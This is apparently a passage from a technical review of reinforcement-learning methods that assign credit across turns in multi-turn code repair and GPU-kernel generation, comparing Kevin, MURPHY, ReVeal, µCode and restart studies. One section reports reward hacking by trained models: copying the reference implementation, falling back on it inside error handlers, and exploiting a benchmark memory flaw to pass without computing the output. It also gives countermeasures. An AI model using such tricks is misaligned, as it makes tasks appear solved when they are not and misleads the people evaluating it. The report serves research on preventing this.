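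To get advantages, Baronio and colleagues pool every turn of every session on a task (64 examples in their final run) and normalise the rewards as GRPO does. Suppose the invented session was the one success in a group of four, each with four turns. At γ = 0.4, the wrong guess gets −0.15, the log line +0.23, the misplaced copy +1.18 and the fix +3.55. The rule now discourages the wrong guess, but only because it came first. Every turn in the failed sessions still gets the same penalty, −0.40, even if it added a sensible log line.

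*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies two problems with giving every turn the session's total reward. The total includes rewards from before the turn, which the turn could not affect. The calculation also subtracts the reward expected at the start of the session, when it should subtract the reward expected at the start of the turn. Kevin's sum leaves out earlier rewards, so it avoids the first problem. It keeps a version of the second, because the pooled average ignores how promising the situation was when the turn began. The paper describes both problems as bias, but in the basic policy update they mainly add noise, since neither the earlier rewards nor the subtracted average depends on what the policy does at that turn. That noise can still mean that training needs more examples, each of which must be tested on a GPU.

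*Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on kernels, compares each turn only with the same turn in other sessions. It also leaves a session's own result out of the average used for comparison. If one session in four succeeds, its result of 1 is then compared with an average of 0 instead of 0.25. Models trained this way solved more tasks at every turn than models trained with the usual GRPO average. The size of the effect is surprising, because with 16 sessions the correction enlarges each advantage by only about 7%, though it grows when few sessions reach the later turns.

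### How much credit to pass back

Baronio and colleagues trained models with the sum and the maximum, each at γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.8, and tested them in sessions of eight turns. The sum with γ = 0.4 did best over the full eight turns, but the maximum with γ = 0.8 did better in shorter sessions. The researchers had expected the maximum to win because they wanted each session to produce one very fast kernel rather than several decent ones.

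The model trained with the sum at γ = 0.4 made weaker first attempts than the other models but improved more afterwards. This is hard to explain, because a low γ makes a turn's own score count for more, which should favour good first attempts. Baronio and colleagues lacked the computing power to run many such comparisons, so 0.4 may not be the best value in general.

Passing back some credit has better support. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu and colleagues use γ = 1. When they set γ to 0, so that each turn earned only its own score, the quality of first attempts fell substantially. They attribute this to the first turn no longer receiving credit for its effect on later ones. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because training with γ = 0 rewards the first turn only for its own quality, which one might expect to improve. Perhaps the later scores add information about how good the first kernel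 was, since a sound design is easier to build on.

With γ = 1 and a single success at the end, their rule again gives all four turns of the invented session a reward of 1. Kevin's kernel sessions avoid this because a model that writes a correct kernel at turn 1 can also score at every later turn, so the rule still favours early success.

### Faster kernels, but no more correct ones

For comparison, Baronio and colleagues trained the same base model with GRPO on single attempts. They then had each model write 128 programs per task, divided into sessions of different lengths. The table shows the share of 100 unseen tasks for which at least one program was correct, followed by the average speed of the best kernel relative to the reference. Tasks with no correct kernel are given a speed of zero.

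| Training | 128 sessions of 1 turn | 32 sessions of 4 turns | 16 sessions of 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond QwQ-32B | 54%, 0.42x | 52%, 0.47x | 57%, 0.53x |
| Single attempts | 73%, 0.70x | 79%, 0.81x | 82%, 0.85x |
| Multi-turn (Kevin) | 76%, 0.65x | 83%, 1.02x | 82%, 1.10x |

With eight turns and many tries, Kevin and the model trained on single attempts each found a correct kernel for 82% of the tasks. Their average success rates per session were also close, at 46% for Kevin and 45% for the other model. Multi-turn training raised the speed from 0.85x to 1.10x. Correctness matters more than speed in debugging, where the aim is a program that works, and the way of assigning credit made almost no difference to correctness.

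We can still learn something about persistence from the speed gain. In single-attempt training, a kernel that would work but for one syntax error scores zero, and so does an ambitious optimisation that fails. Baronio and colleagues think this taught the model to avoid risks. When a later turn can succeed and pass some of its credit back to a failed attempt, risks become worth taking. In one session Kevin reordered the loops in a kernel and slowed it to 0.61x. It tried the same idea at the next turn with a better order and reached 1.19x. Three turns later it found another change that brought the kernel to 1.93x. This resembles turns 3 and 4 of the invented session, where the assistant rightly keeps a good idea after a bad result.

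However, some of the gain may have come from more data, because multi-turn training used 64 programs per task at each step, while single-attempt training used 16.

### Why rewards for compiling failed

Rewards for partial progress are meant to help a struggling model, but the model can learn to collect them without solving the problem. When Baronio and colleagues added rewards for code that parsed, compiled or ran, smaller models learned, for instance, to write kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers. A debugging assistant rewarded for programs that run without crashing could have the same problem, since the wrong guess about rounding doesn't cause a crash. Discounted credit is safer in this respect because a kernel that merely compiles gets no reward unless a correct one follows.

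Even the score for correct kernels led to reward hacking. Some models copied the PyTorch reference, which is correct by definition and scores 1.3. Others wrote a broken kernel and wrapped it in error-handling code that fell back on the reference. A subtler flaw in KernelBench itself let kernels pass after computing only part of the output, because the benchmark ran the reference first and the tested kernel could then reuse the memory holding the right answer.

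Baronio and colleagues noticed that hacking was most common when tasks were too hard for the model. GRPO makes this worse by giving a very large advantage to a cheat that is the only success in its group. They responded with a stronger base model, a different order of execution and strict checks that gave zero to any program using PyTorch's own operators. *Dr. Kernel* suggests that such checks are essential, because training without them stopped improving after about 50 steps.

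### MURPHY: several repairs of the same failure

Kevin follows each failed program with a single next attempt, which makes it hard to distinguish a promising failure from a lucky recovery. *MURPHY* (2025, revised 2026), a method developed partly at Amazon, generates several repairs of each failed program. In most of its experiments, the policy writes eight programs for a problem, then writes eight repairs of each one that fails, given that program and its test results. This produces a tree of up to 72 programs.

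Each program $v$ has an immediate reward $r(v)$, the proportion of tests it passes. MURPHY then works backwards from the last turn and computes an adjusted reward $\tilde r(v)$. It offers two rules, which use the set of repairs $C(v)$ made from that program:

$$\text{MARS:}\quad \tilde r(v) = \max\Big(r(v),\ \max_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)\Big)$$

$$\text{MERS:}\quad \tilde r(v) = \frac{r(v) + \gamma \cdot \operatorname{mean}_{u \in C(v)} \tilde r(u)}{Z(v)}$$

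MARS (Max Reward Strategy) takes the best result that the program or any of its repairs achieved. MERS (Mean Reward Strategy) combines the program's own result with the average result of its repairs. With two turns, $Z(v)$ is 2 for a failed first program, so MERS is an ordinary average of these two values when γ = 1. A program that needs no repair keeps its own reward under both rules.

Suppose the policy writes three programs. A and B each pass 6 of 10 tests, and C passes all 10. To keep the example small, A and B get two repairs each instead of eight. The table shows the adjusted rewards with γ = 1 and, in brackets, the advantages GRPO computes from them.

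| First program | Tests passed | Tests its repairs pass | MARS | MERS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 6 and 6 | 0.6 (−1.41) | 0.6 (−0.84) |
| B | 6 of 10 | 10 and 4 | 1.0 (+0.71) | 0.65 (−0.56) |
| C | 10 of 10 | none needed | 1.0 (+0.71) | 1.0 (+1.40) |

Both rules rank B above A, although the two programs pass the same number of tests, but only MARS encourages the policy to write B. MARS rewards B as much as solving the problem at once, whereas MERS scores B only slightly higher than A and still treats it as a failure.

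MURPHY compares repairs only with other repairs of the same program. B's two repairs get +1 and −1. A's repairs did equally well, so both get 0 and contribute nothing to training. These comparisons come close to the exact definition of credit in Zhang's survey, since the repairs being compared start from the same state. Starting from the same state is easy in short programming problems, because the text of the conversation is the whole state.

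The credit MURPHY assigns depends heavily on the branches. If we apply it to the four-turn session as a single line with no alternative repairs, MARS gives every turn 1.0, which is uniform credit again. The general version of MERS divides by the number of turns from the current one to the limit. With γ = 1 it gives the four turns 0.26, 0.45, 0.75 and 1.0, so the misplaced copy again gets more credit than the log line.

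Credit assignment improves with branches. For example, the policy might start the session in two ways, guessing about rounding in one and adding the log line in the other. If a repair succeeds 10% of the time after the guess and 50% of the time after the log line, and failed repairs still pass 6 tests, MERS gives the guess 0.62 on average and the log line 0.70. With eight repairs after each, MARS gives the guess full credit in 57% of cases and the log line in more than 99%. Both methods give the log line more credit, even though it doesn't fix anything itself.

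### Does the credit go to informative failures?

*MURPHY* justifies MARS by arguing that a failed program deserves credit if the feedback it produces makes a later repair possible. For example, a failure might expose a forgotten edge case. But MARS gives credit based only on whether a later repair succeeded, and repairs can succeed for reasons other than that feedback.

One is that a repair can succeed by luck. If each of $k$ repairs succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^k$. Suppose a policy would solve a certain problem 20% of the time whatever feedback it read. With eight repairs, an uninformative failure then gets full credit 83% of the time. If the policy writes two such failures, there is a 28% chance that exactly one gets full credit, and the update will favour that one even though both are equally uninformative. MERS is less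 sensitive to luck, since one lucky success among eight repairs changes the average only a little.

MARS also barely distinguishes between failures when the policy is good at repair. A failure whose repairs succeed 50% of the time gets almost the same credit as one whose repairs succeed 90% of the time, because at least one of eight repairs is nearly certain to succeed in both cases. A failed program may also lead to successful repairs simply because it was close to correct. One that passes 9 of 10 tests is usually easier to repair than one that passes none, even if its error message is useless.

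An informative failure will still receive more credit on average, so the claim is right as a tendency. A proper test would generate some repairs with the real feedback and others with feedback from a different problem, as Gehring and colleagues did when evaluating RLEF. If a failure's repairs succeed equally often either way, the failure was not informative. The experiments in *MURPHY* measure final success rates without this control.

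### Results against GRPO-MT, µCode and ReVeal

The main baseline is GRPO-MT, a multi-turn version of GRPO. It generates 72 initial programs, makes one repair attempt on each that fails, and rewards everything the policy wrote according to the final result, which is the uniform credit described at the start. Another baseline is µCode (Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*), which rewards each program individually.

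The experiments used small models from the Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families, and most of the training used 1,000 programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, Qwen3-4B trained with MURPHY solved 67.6% of the medium problems within five attempts, compared with 63.2% for µCode, 61.6% for ReVeal and 60.6% for GRPO-MT. On the hard problems, MURPHY reached 24.3%, µCode 20.1%, and ReVeal and GRPO-MT 19.1% each. ReVeal ran with its own prompts and procedure, so its comparison with MURPHY is a little less direct. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and three attempts, MURPHY and µCode tied on the hard problems at 8.9%.

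The next table separates first attempts from later repairs on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. Each cell shows the percentage solved at the first attempt and within three attempts. The figure in brackets is the net gain as a share of the problems the first attempt failed to solve, which roughly measures how often later attempts recover from a failure.

| Model | Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
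|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | None | 37.2 → 46.0 (14%) | 19.9 → 29.6 (12%) |
| | GRPO-MT | 39.0 → 41.9 (5%) | 28.3 → 33.6 (7%) |
| | MURPHY, MERS | 37.4 → 41.9 (7%) | 27.9 → 34.4 (9%) |
| | MURPHY, MARS | 45.5 → 52.2 (12%) | 29.3 → 39.7 (15%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 74.2 → 80.1 (23%) | 43.5 → 53.9 (19%) |
| | GRPO-MT | 70.3 → 82.1 (40%) | 46.0 → 58.5 (23%) |
| | MURPHY, MERS | 78.5 → 85.6 (33%) | 45.1 → 60.9 (29%) |
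| | MURPHY, MARS | 79.7 → 86.6 (34%) | 44.7 → 62.0 (31%) |

*MURPHY* reports its largest gain over the next-best result, 6.2 percentage points, for OLMo on HumanEval. The next-best result there came from the untrained model, because both GRPO-MT and µCode made OLMo worse. MURPHY's advantage in this case comes entirely from better first programs, since the MURPHY-trained model repaired 12% of its failures and the untrained model repaired 14%.

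The results for Qwen on MBPP are clearer evidence of learning to repair. MURPHY barely changed the first attempts, but the share of failures that the model repaired rose from 19% to 31%. On HumanEval, GRPO-MT had the highest repair rate, at 40%, partly because its first programs had become worse, leaving more easy mistakes to correct, but MURPHY still solved more problems in total.

The benefit of MARS also differed between the two models. For OLMo on HumanEval, MERS did no better than GRPO-MT, while MARS did ten points better. The paper's explanation is that averaging dilutes rare successes, which fits a weak model whose repairs seldom work. For Qwen, MERS achieved most of the improvement over GRPO-MT, and MARS added only about one point, which is within the variation between runs.

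MURPHY differs from GRPO-MT in how it samples programs as well as in how it assigns credit. It makes fewer first attempts and compares many repairs of the same failure, which could help on its own. Qwen's results improved even with MERS, the weaker credit rule, which suggests that it may. The paper has no experiment that separates the two effects by keeping the tree of repairs but giving each program only its own test result. It does show that MURPHY still outperformed GRPO-MT with up to 4,000 training problems and with two other ways of organising the repair attempts.

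### Speed and the cost of branching

Kevin's discount and MERS both give the policy a reason to solve a problem in one turn rather than two, but MARS does not. *LEAP* (2026), another method for training models to write GPU kernels, makes this preference for fewer turns depend on difficulty. It gives large rewards to sessions that succeed after several turns while the model is weak, then penalizes needless extra turns once a task has become easy. This raised accuracy at every turn compared with multi-turn GRPO. The idea is attractive for a debugging assistant, although a penalty for extra turns could also discourage it from checking a diagnosis before editing.

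With branching, a problem needs 72 programs for two turns, 584 for three and 4,680 for four if every program fails and gets eight repairs. MURPHY avoids part of the resulting computation by *pruning*, or dropping some of the programs before the update. The better of its two methods keeps the groups of repairs with the most varied results, since identical results produce no advantages. Keeping 40 of the 72 programs cut the average training step from 73 to 57 seconds and lowered Qwen3-1.7B's scores by less than one point. The policy must still write and test all 72 programs, so almost all the time saved comes from the update.

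Because MURPHY prunes before it passes rewards back, this kind of pruning can remove the credit that the method is meant to give to informative failures. If all eight repairs of a failed program succeed, their results do not vary, so the method is likely to drop them. The failed program then keeps only its own low score, even though it was informative enough for the policy to repair it every time.

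Training on longer sessions has not yet improved results. Training Qwen3-1.7B on three turns instead of two lowered its HumanEval score from 86.6% to 83.9% and left its MBPP score about the same. Full branching is infeasible for repository work with dozens of turns, so a trainer would have to choose a few points where it would branch.

### ReVeal: credit for writing tests

Kevin and MURPHY reward a turn that gathers information only through the programs that come after it. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards one way of gathering information, writing tests. Its policy alternates between writing code and writing tests. During training, a test-writing turn earns the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes, plus the change in the code's pass rate at the next turn. A code-writing turn earns only its own change in pass rate, so the policy cannot raise its reward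 by writing trivial code that makes its tests look good. Both kinds of turn also share in a reward for the final program. If turn 2 of the invented session had written one valid test that exposed the shared list, it would have earned 1 for the test and −0.1 for the misplaced copy that followed, or 0.9 together. The bonus counts only the next turn, so it would miss the fix at turn 4, but the test would still earn far more than a wrong guess. Compared with rewarding only the final result, these rewards raised success with eight turns from 27.4% to 30.4% on CodeContests and from 36.1% to 37.7% on LiveCodeBench. They also stopped the policy from breaking programs that were already correct, which had happened in 2.4% and 1.3% of cases. The method needs a known correct solution during training, and it took about 23 hours to train Qwen3-4B in *MURPHY*'s comparison, while MURPHY took 11.

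## Scoring each program on its own: µCode, and tests of repairing against starting again

Kevin and MURPHY pass credit backwards because a failed program may help the policy write a better one later. Jain and colleagues, who presented µCode at ICML in 2025, argue that training can instead score each program on its own, because a policy can write a correct program at any turn, whatever it wrote before. If they are right, it is unclear why a model should see its failed attempts at all, and several later experiments compare repairing a failed program with starting again.

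### One-step recoverability

A µCode session runs much like one in RLEF. The policy reads a problem $x$ and writes a complete program $y$ at each turn. It gets feedback from one public test and has at most three turns.

The argument uses two standard quantities. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. $V^*(s)$ is the expected total reward from acting optimally from $s$ onward. The difference, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, measures how much worse $a$ is than the best action available in $s$.

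Jain and colleagues call a task *one-step recoverable* if $A^*(s,a) \le 1$ for every state and action. As written, every task meets this condition, because no action is better than the best one and $A^*$ never rises above zero. What matters is how far below zero it can fall. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, a later method built on the same idea, give both limits:

$$-1 \le A^*(s,a) \le 0.$$

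In other words, a bad turn costs at most one turn's reward.

The case for coding is that a program's correctness depends only on the problem, so we can write its score as $R(x,y)$. An optimal policy can ignore the history and write a correct program at every turn. Suppose each turn earns the score of its own program. After a wrong program, the optimal policy writes a correct one at the next turn, just as it would have done after a right one. The later rewards are the same in both cases and cancel out, which leaves

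$$A^*(s,y) = R(x,y) - \max_{y'} R(x,y').$$

The best program to write now is then simply the one that scores highest now.

Jain and colleagues use this property to limit how far a trained policy $\pi$ can fall short of the expert $\pi^*$ that it imitates:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le O\big(T(\varepsilon + \rho_N)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $T$ is the number of turns, $\varepsilon$ measures the gap between the expert and the closest policy that the model can represent, and $\rho_N$ is the average error left over from $N$ rounds of learning. For each turn, the proof multiplies how much the policy departs from the expert by the reward lost by departing, then adds up the results. Recoverability caps the reward lost by departing at 1. Without the cap, one departure could lose the reward from every remaining turn, and the bound would grow with $T^2$. With ten turns and a 2% chance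 of departing at each, the loss is around 0.2 turns' worth of reward with the cap and around 2 without it.

So mistakes do not compound, but the bound does not determine how large $\varepsilon$ is. The optimal policy can ignore failed programs because it never writes any, whereas a real model does write them and may need the error message to get close to the expert.

### How µCode trains the policy

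µCode repeats four steps.

1. The current policy works through the training problems in sessions of up to three turns. All its programs and their test results go into a growing collection.
2. A *verifier* learns from those results to score correct programs above incorrect ones. It is a reward model that reads the problem and one program, without the history.
3. For each problem, the verifier picks the highest-scoring program in the collection. This program becomes the target for every history on that problem.
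4. Fine-tuning trains the policy to write the target after reading each history.

Jain and colleagues ran two rounds, starting each from the released model. The verifier worked better when trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on pairs of correct and incorrect programs than when trained to predict "correct" or "incorrect" directly.

Jain and colleagues found that their smaller model learned more from the verifier's choices than when they used any program that passed the tests as the target, even though the tests already show which programs are correct. They think the verifier's targets help the policy recover better at each turn. The verifier can also supply a target for problems the policy has never solved, which may help too, although that target is a wrong program.

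At test time, µCode can also write five programs per turn. It keeps one that passes the public test and uses the verifier's score to break ties.

### Results, including the losses

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on 374 problems from MBPP. Their main baseline, Multi-STaR, fine-tunes the model on whole sessions that ended in a correct program. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved within three turns.

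| Training | 1B, MBPP | 1B, HumanEval | 8B, MBPP | 8B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One program per turn* | | | | |
| None beyond the released model | 38.9 | 29.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 |
| Multi-STaR | 36.7 | 33.5 | 57.7 | 59.8 |
| µCode | 37.9 | 35.4 | 62.3 | 57.9 |
| *Best of five per turn* | | | | |
| None beyond the released model | 48.5 | 34.3 | 68.1 | 61.2 |
| Multi-STaR | 47.9 | 39.6 | 68.6 | 63.2 |
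| µCode | 50.7 | 41.7 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

With one program per turn, µCode beat Multi-STaR in three of the four comparisons, most clearly with the 8B model on MBPP. But the untrained 1B model did better on MBPP than the 1B model trained with µCode, and the 8B model trained with µCode came last on HumanEval. It scored 2.5 points below the untrained model there, but that is a difference of only four problems, so it may be noise. With five programs per turn, µCode still led with the 1B model, but with the 8B model it was within a point of Multi-STaR.

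Choosing among five programs helped much more than the training did, and most of the gain came from running the public test on all five. For the 1B µCode model on MBPP, choosing at random solved 37.9% of problems, choosing with the public test alone solved 49.8%, and adding the verifier raised this to 50.7%.

Later evidence on one-step training is mixed. MURPHY, which passes credit back to earlier attempts, solved more contest problems than µCode in the MURPHY paper's own comparison. COBALT's results are more favorable to one-step training. In that work, Chen and colleagues had a reference model attempt contest problems in sessions of up to three turns and kept the sessions that contained a correct program. They cut each session at every turn, had the policy write only the next program from each cut, and rewarded it with the share of hidden tests passed. This training raised Qwen3 8B's score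 on LiveCodeBench from 32.3% to 38.5% in sessions that ran well beyond three turns.

After three revisions, the COBALT model solved 34.9% of the problems, compared with a reported 33.1% and 30.5% for two methods that train on whole sessions. Its first attempts were weaker than theirs, so it gained more from revising. The training data differed, so the comparison is loose, but a model can evidently learn to revise without credit for later turns.

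One-step training can also make a model too ready to revise. Chen and colleagues swapped the expected outputs of two public tests so that a correct program appeared to fail. Every model they tested got worse over successive turns, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The number of edits made to satisfy the false tests rose from 229 for the original Qwen3 8B to 855 after fine-tuning and COBALT. Adding examples with misleading feedback to the training data reduced it to 85. Persistence includes keeping a correct program when the feedback is wrong, and a model has little chance to learn this if every failure message in its training is true.

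### What µCode does with the log line

In the session about the wrong totals, only the turn-4 program is correct. If the verifier ranks it highest, µCode produces these four training examples:

| What the policy reads | What it did in the session | What µCode trains it to write |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report | Edited the rounding code | The turn-4 program |
| The above, and totals that are still wrong | Added a log line | The turn-4 program |
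| The above, and log output showing a shared list | Copied the list in the wrong place | The turn-4 program |
| The above, and a newly failing test | Copied the list in the right place | The turn-4 program |

The last two examples teach repair well. In both, the context shows that two requests share a list, and the policy learns to copy the list in the right place, even after a failed attempt. It never learns to imitate the wrong guess or the misplaced copy, both of which uniform credit would reinforce.

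The first two examples train the policy to fix a shared list even though nothing it has read points to that list. The log line is never a training target, so the policy learns to use log output but not to produce it, and on the next bug it will attempt a fix without logging first.

Scoring each program on its own can greatly lower the success rate. Suppose ten equally common causes lead to the same report of wrong totals, and a log line reveals which one is present. A policy with two turns always succeeds if it adds the log line and then fixes the cause, but succeeds only 20% of the time if it guesses twice. At turn 1, though, a guess has a 10% chance of being correct and the log line has none, so this scoring rule gives the guess a higher expected score.

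The definition of one-step recoverability still holds here. Guessing first lowers the chance of success from 100% to 20%, so $A^*$ is −0.8, which is within the limits. Any session whose only reward is 1 for success stays within them, because no action can lower the expected reward by more than 1. But the cancellation in the argument for coding fails, because the rewards at turn 2 now depend on what the policy did at turn 1, which determines the information available to it.

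The argument therefore works when the prompt contains everything needed to write the program. MBPP and HumanEval prompts nearly do, so good results on them cannot show that the argument extends to debugging. In a repository, a strong model might find the shared list by reading the code, but it can't learn the timing of requests or the replies of another company's server without running something. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not be enough when earlier turns have left the model with too little information, misleading feedback or a wrong understanding of the problem.

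### Does seeing the failed program help?

If one-step recoverability holds, a model that starts again from the original problem should do about as well as one that sees its earlier failures. Olausson and colleagues tested this in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). According to *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, they found that GPT-4 benefited substantially from repairing its own programs, while weaker models such as GPT-3.5 often failed to improve or got worse. They also found that repair was often no better than making more independent attempts with the same budget.

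*Try Again, Don't Look Back*, from July 2026, separates the effect of seeing a failed program from the effect of seeing the test results. It tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short Python problems, with up to eight retries after a failed first attempt. In a placebo condition, the model saw its failed program and was told only that it was wrong. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the end.

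| What the model sees at each retry | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original problem only | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| The failed program and a bare notice of failure (placebo) | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of the problems at its first attempt. Its success rate was 12.2 points higher after repair with test output, and 18.3 points higher after eight blind retries. At 1.5B and 3B, seeing the failed program lowered success by 6 to 7 points. Real test output gave no statistically detectable improvement over the placebo at any model size, although the feedback quoted inputs from the tests used for scoring, which should have favoured it.

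The paper attributes the loss to anchoring, because models that saw their failed programs kept returning near-copies of them. Adding solved examples from other problems had no measurable effect, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the loss. Asking the models to diagnose the failure first reduced the copying, but they then wrote 2.5 to 5.5 times as much text as they did with blind retries.

Anchoring did less harm to models whose first attempts succeeded more often. The placebo lowered the score of a DeepSeek model that solved 20% of the problems at first by 13.8 points, and that of the 7B Qwen model, which solved 71%, by 1.9 points. Across six configurations from the two model families, first-attempt success and this loss were closely related, with a correlation of 0.96. Six configurations is a small sample, but both families followed the same trend.

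İşcan found a similar effect. Blind retries solved 18 more of the 290 cases than retries that showed only the failed program, and adding facts from the tests only closed this gap. The two studies' results differ on whether test details are better than a placebo, but feedback did not beat a fresh start for models under 7B in either study.

None of these models were trained in multi-turn repair. RLEF made its 70B model much better at using feedback, so training may be able to remove some of the anchoring.

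Larger models also do better at repair without special training. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* compared five attempts with error messages to five independent attempts on HumanEval. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the problems with independent attempts and 76.8% with repair. Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair, at 93.3% against 90.9%, as did Llama 4 Scout, at 89.6% against 86.0%. Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. However, the models always chose the most probable token when repairing and sampled at random when starting again, so the sampling method may explain some of the difference.

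The paper also reports that repair used up to 54% fewer tokens. Much of this saving must come from repair stopping once a program passed, while the other method always produced five programs. For the 70B model, each repair attempt used more tokens than each independent attempt.

The type of error may be a better guide to whether to repair a program. The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors but only about 45% of cases where the program ran and gave the wrong answer. A model can see what to change from an undefined-name error, but a wrong answer could have many causes.

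### Decline over attempts and fresh starts

Adnan and Kuhn measured how quickly repair stops working for 18 models, with six attempts at each HumanEval problem. For most of them, the fitted decay rate λ was between about 0.5 and 1.1, so repair became half as effective roughly every one or two attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure.

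A decline like this can occur even if a long conversation does not harm the model, because the solvable problems run out. Suppose a model has failed 100 problems. It has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 of them at each new attempt, and it can never solve the other 50. Successive attempts then fix 25, 12.5 and 6.25 problems on average, which gives λ = 0.69, although the model is as good at its third attempt as at its first.

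Adnan and Kuhn's experiment with fresh starts gives better evidence of harm. They cleared everything but the original problem from the conversation once the fitted curve had fallen by 50% or 80%, and kept the total at six attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, this meant restarting after one or two repairs.

| Model | No fresh start | Restart at 50% decline | Restart at 80% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
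| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

All nine models that Adnan and Kuhn tested improved with at least one of the two restart times. Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem when they restarted early, perhaps because restarting discarded programs that were nearly right. The experiment supports restarting, but it does not show that the fitted curve gives the best time to restart. Adnan and Kuhn calculated the restart times from the same benchmark they used for testing, and did not compare them with arbitrary restart times or with six independent attempts.

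### Stronger models and real repositories

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that anchoring badly hurt five agents much stronger than the models in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. The trend in that earlier paper, if it continued, would have meant no harm to strong models. Li, Liu and colleagues gave each agent a task that another agent had already submitted as complete, with work that failed the hidden tests. The new agent saw the request and the changed files, but nobody told it that the work was wrong.

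On repository tasks, agents that inherited earlier work had success rates 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than when they started clean on the same tasks. GPT-6-Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash from 72.2% to 20.0%. The inherited work was usually close to correct, and half of the submissions passed at least 98.4% of the hidden tests. In 58.9% to 88.2% of the failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start, although the same agents passed most of those tests from a clean start. No agent discarded the earlier changes, although this was always possible.

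So a nearly correct program can be a very bad starting point if the model treats it as finished. In the earlier experiments, the models at least had the information that the program had failed, but this is probably not enough. In 11 of the 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues examined, GPT-6-Sol identified the defect and tried to repair it, but the runs still failed.

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually did better by continuing a run than by restarting. They used 147,002 recorded runs on repository issues, by models including Qwen3-Coder 480B, and simulated a restart by stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded run on the same issue. Both runs shared one token budget. Continuing solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 configurations. With 75,000 tokens in total, the Qwen3-Coder agent solved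 46.2% of issues when it continued and 41.5% when a trained predictor chose which runs to restart.

This result provides little evidence about anchoring, because restarting does worse mainly by wasting the tokens already used. The replacement run had only 55,000 tokens left and had to explore the repository again. When Srinivasan and colleagues removed the token limit, the predictor's choices scored within 0.2 points of random restarts. The simulated restarts also came so early that only a third of the Qwen3-Coder runs had edited any code, so most had no failed fix to anchor on.

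Srinivasan and colleagues also found that after 20,000 tokens their predictors could not predict which of two runs on the same issue would succeed. The predictors had learned to recognise hard issues, where a restart is likely to fail too.

Other results suggest that what an agent keeps from a failed run matters more than whether it restarts. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) stopped runs that a small model predicted would fail and gave the agent a new conversation and budget. A plain restart raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the agent could also inspect the old edits and choose whether to apply them, the rate reached 71.8%. Wang and colleagues had considered passing on a written summary of the failed run, but noticed that long summaries led the agent to repeat the same faulty reasoning.

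*PAUSE* (2026) does the reverse, keeping the investigation and dropping the edits. Its agents return to the point just before they first changed the source code and continue with a new plan. With plans from GPT-5.6 Sol, they recovered 79 of 223 failed runs this way. Restarting from scratch with the same plans recovered 81, but took twice as many model calls. The agents had evidently learned something useful before their first edit, and keeping it saved them from finding it again.

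### What a reward for restarting would need

Like the log line, a restart passes no tests itself and helps only later, so scoring each program on its own can never reward it. To learn to restart, the policy would need restarting as one of its actions, and part of the final program's reward would have to go to that action.

Srinivasan and colleagues define the value of a restart as the replacement's expected success minus the original run's success, the same kind of comparison as in Zhang's exact definition of credit. When a policy decides in the middle of a session, both options should have the same remaining budget. Suppose that after turn 1 of the invented session, the policy fixes the bug 45% of the time if it continues and 50% if it restarts without the rounding hypothesis, so restarting is worth 0.05. After turn 3, it might succeed 70% of the time if it continues but only 30% if it restarts,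 because it would have to discover the shared list again. Restarting is then worth −0.4. A rule that rewards restarting after any failed test would not account for this difference.

Training could estimate both probabilities by branching from the same point, as MURPHY does with repairs, with some branches continuing and others restarting. But the differences may be small, and when success rates are near 50%, it takes about 800 runs of each kind to reduce the standard error of the difference to 2.5 percentage points. An outcome-only reward could also teach the model whether to continue or restart without this branching, but more slowly.

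Turns used before a restart must also count against the budget. If each restart brings a full new allowance of turns, the policy will learn to restart too often. Under a shared budget, abandoning work leaves fewer turns in which to succeed, so the reward for success already accounts for that loss. The policy must also be able to see signs that the current attempt is going badly. Srinivasan and colleagues' results suggest that these signs may be hard to find early in a run, but a failed test after an edit provides more evidence.

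Finally, the policy should be able to choose what to keep. After turn 3, the best action may be to undo the misplaced copy and keep the log output, which combines continuing with starting again. *FC-SWE* (2026), a training method for repository repair, imposes one such combination. After each failed attempt, it restores the original code and shows the policy the failed patch and the test output. The policy therefore practices using evidence from a failure without building on the faulty edits. But because the reset is automatic, the policy doesn't practice deciding when to restart.

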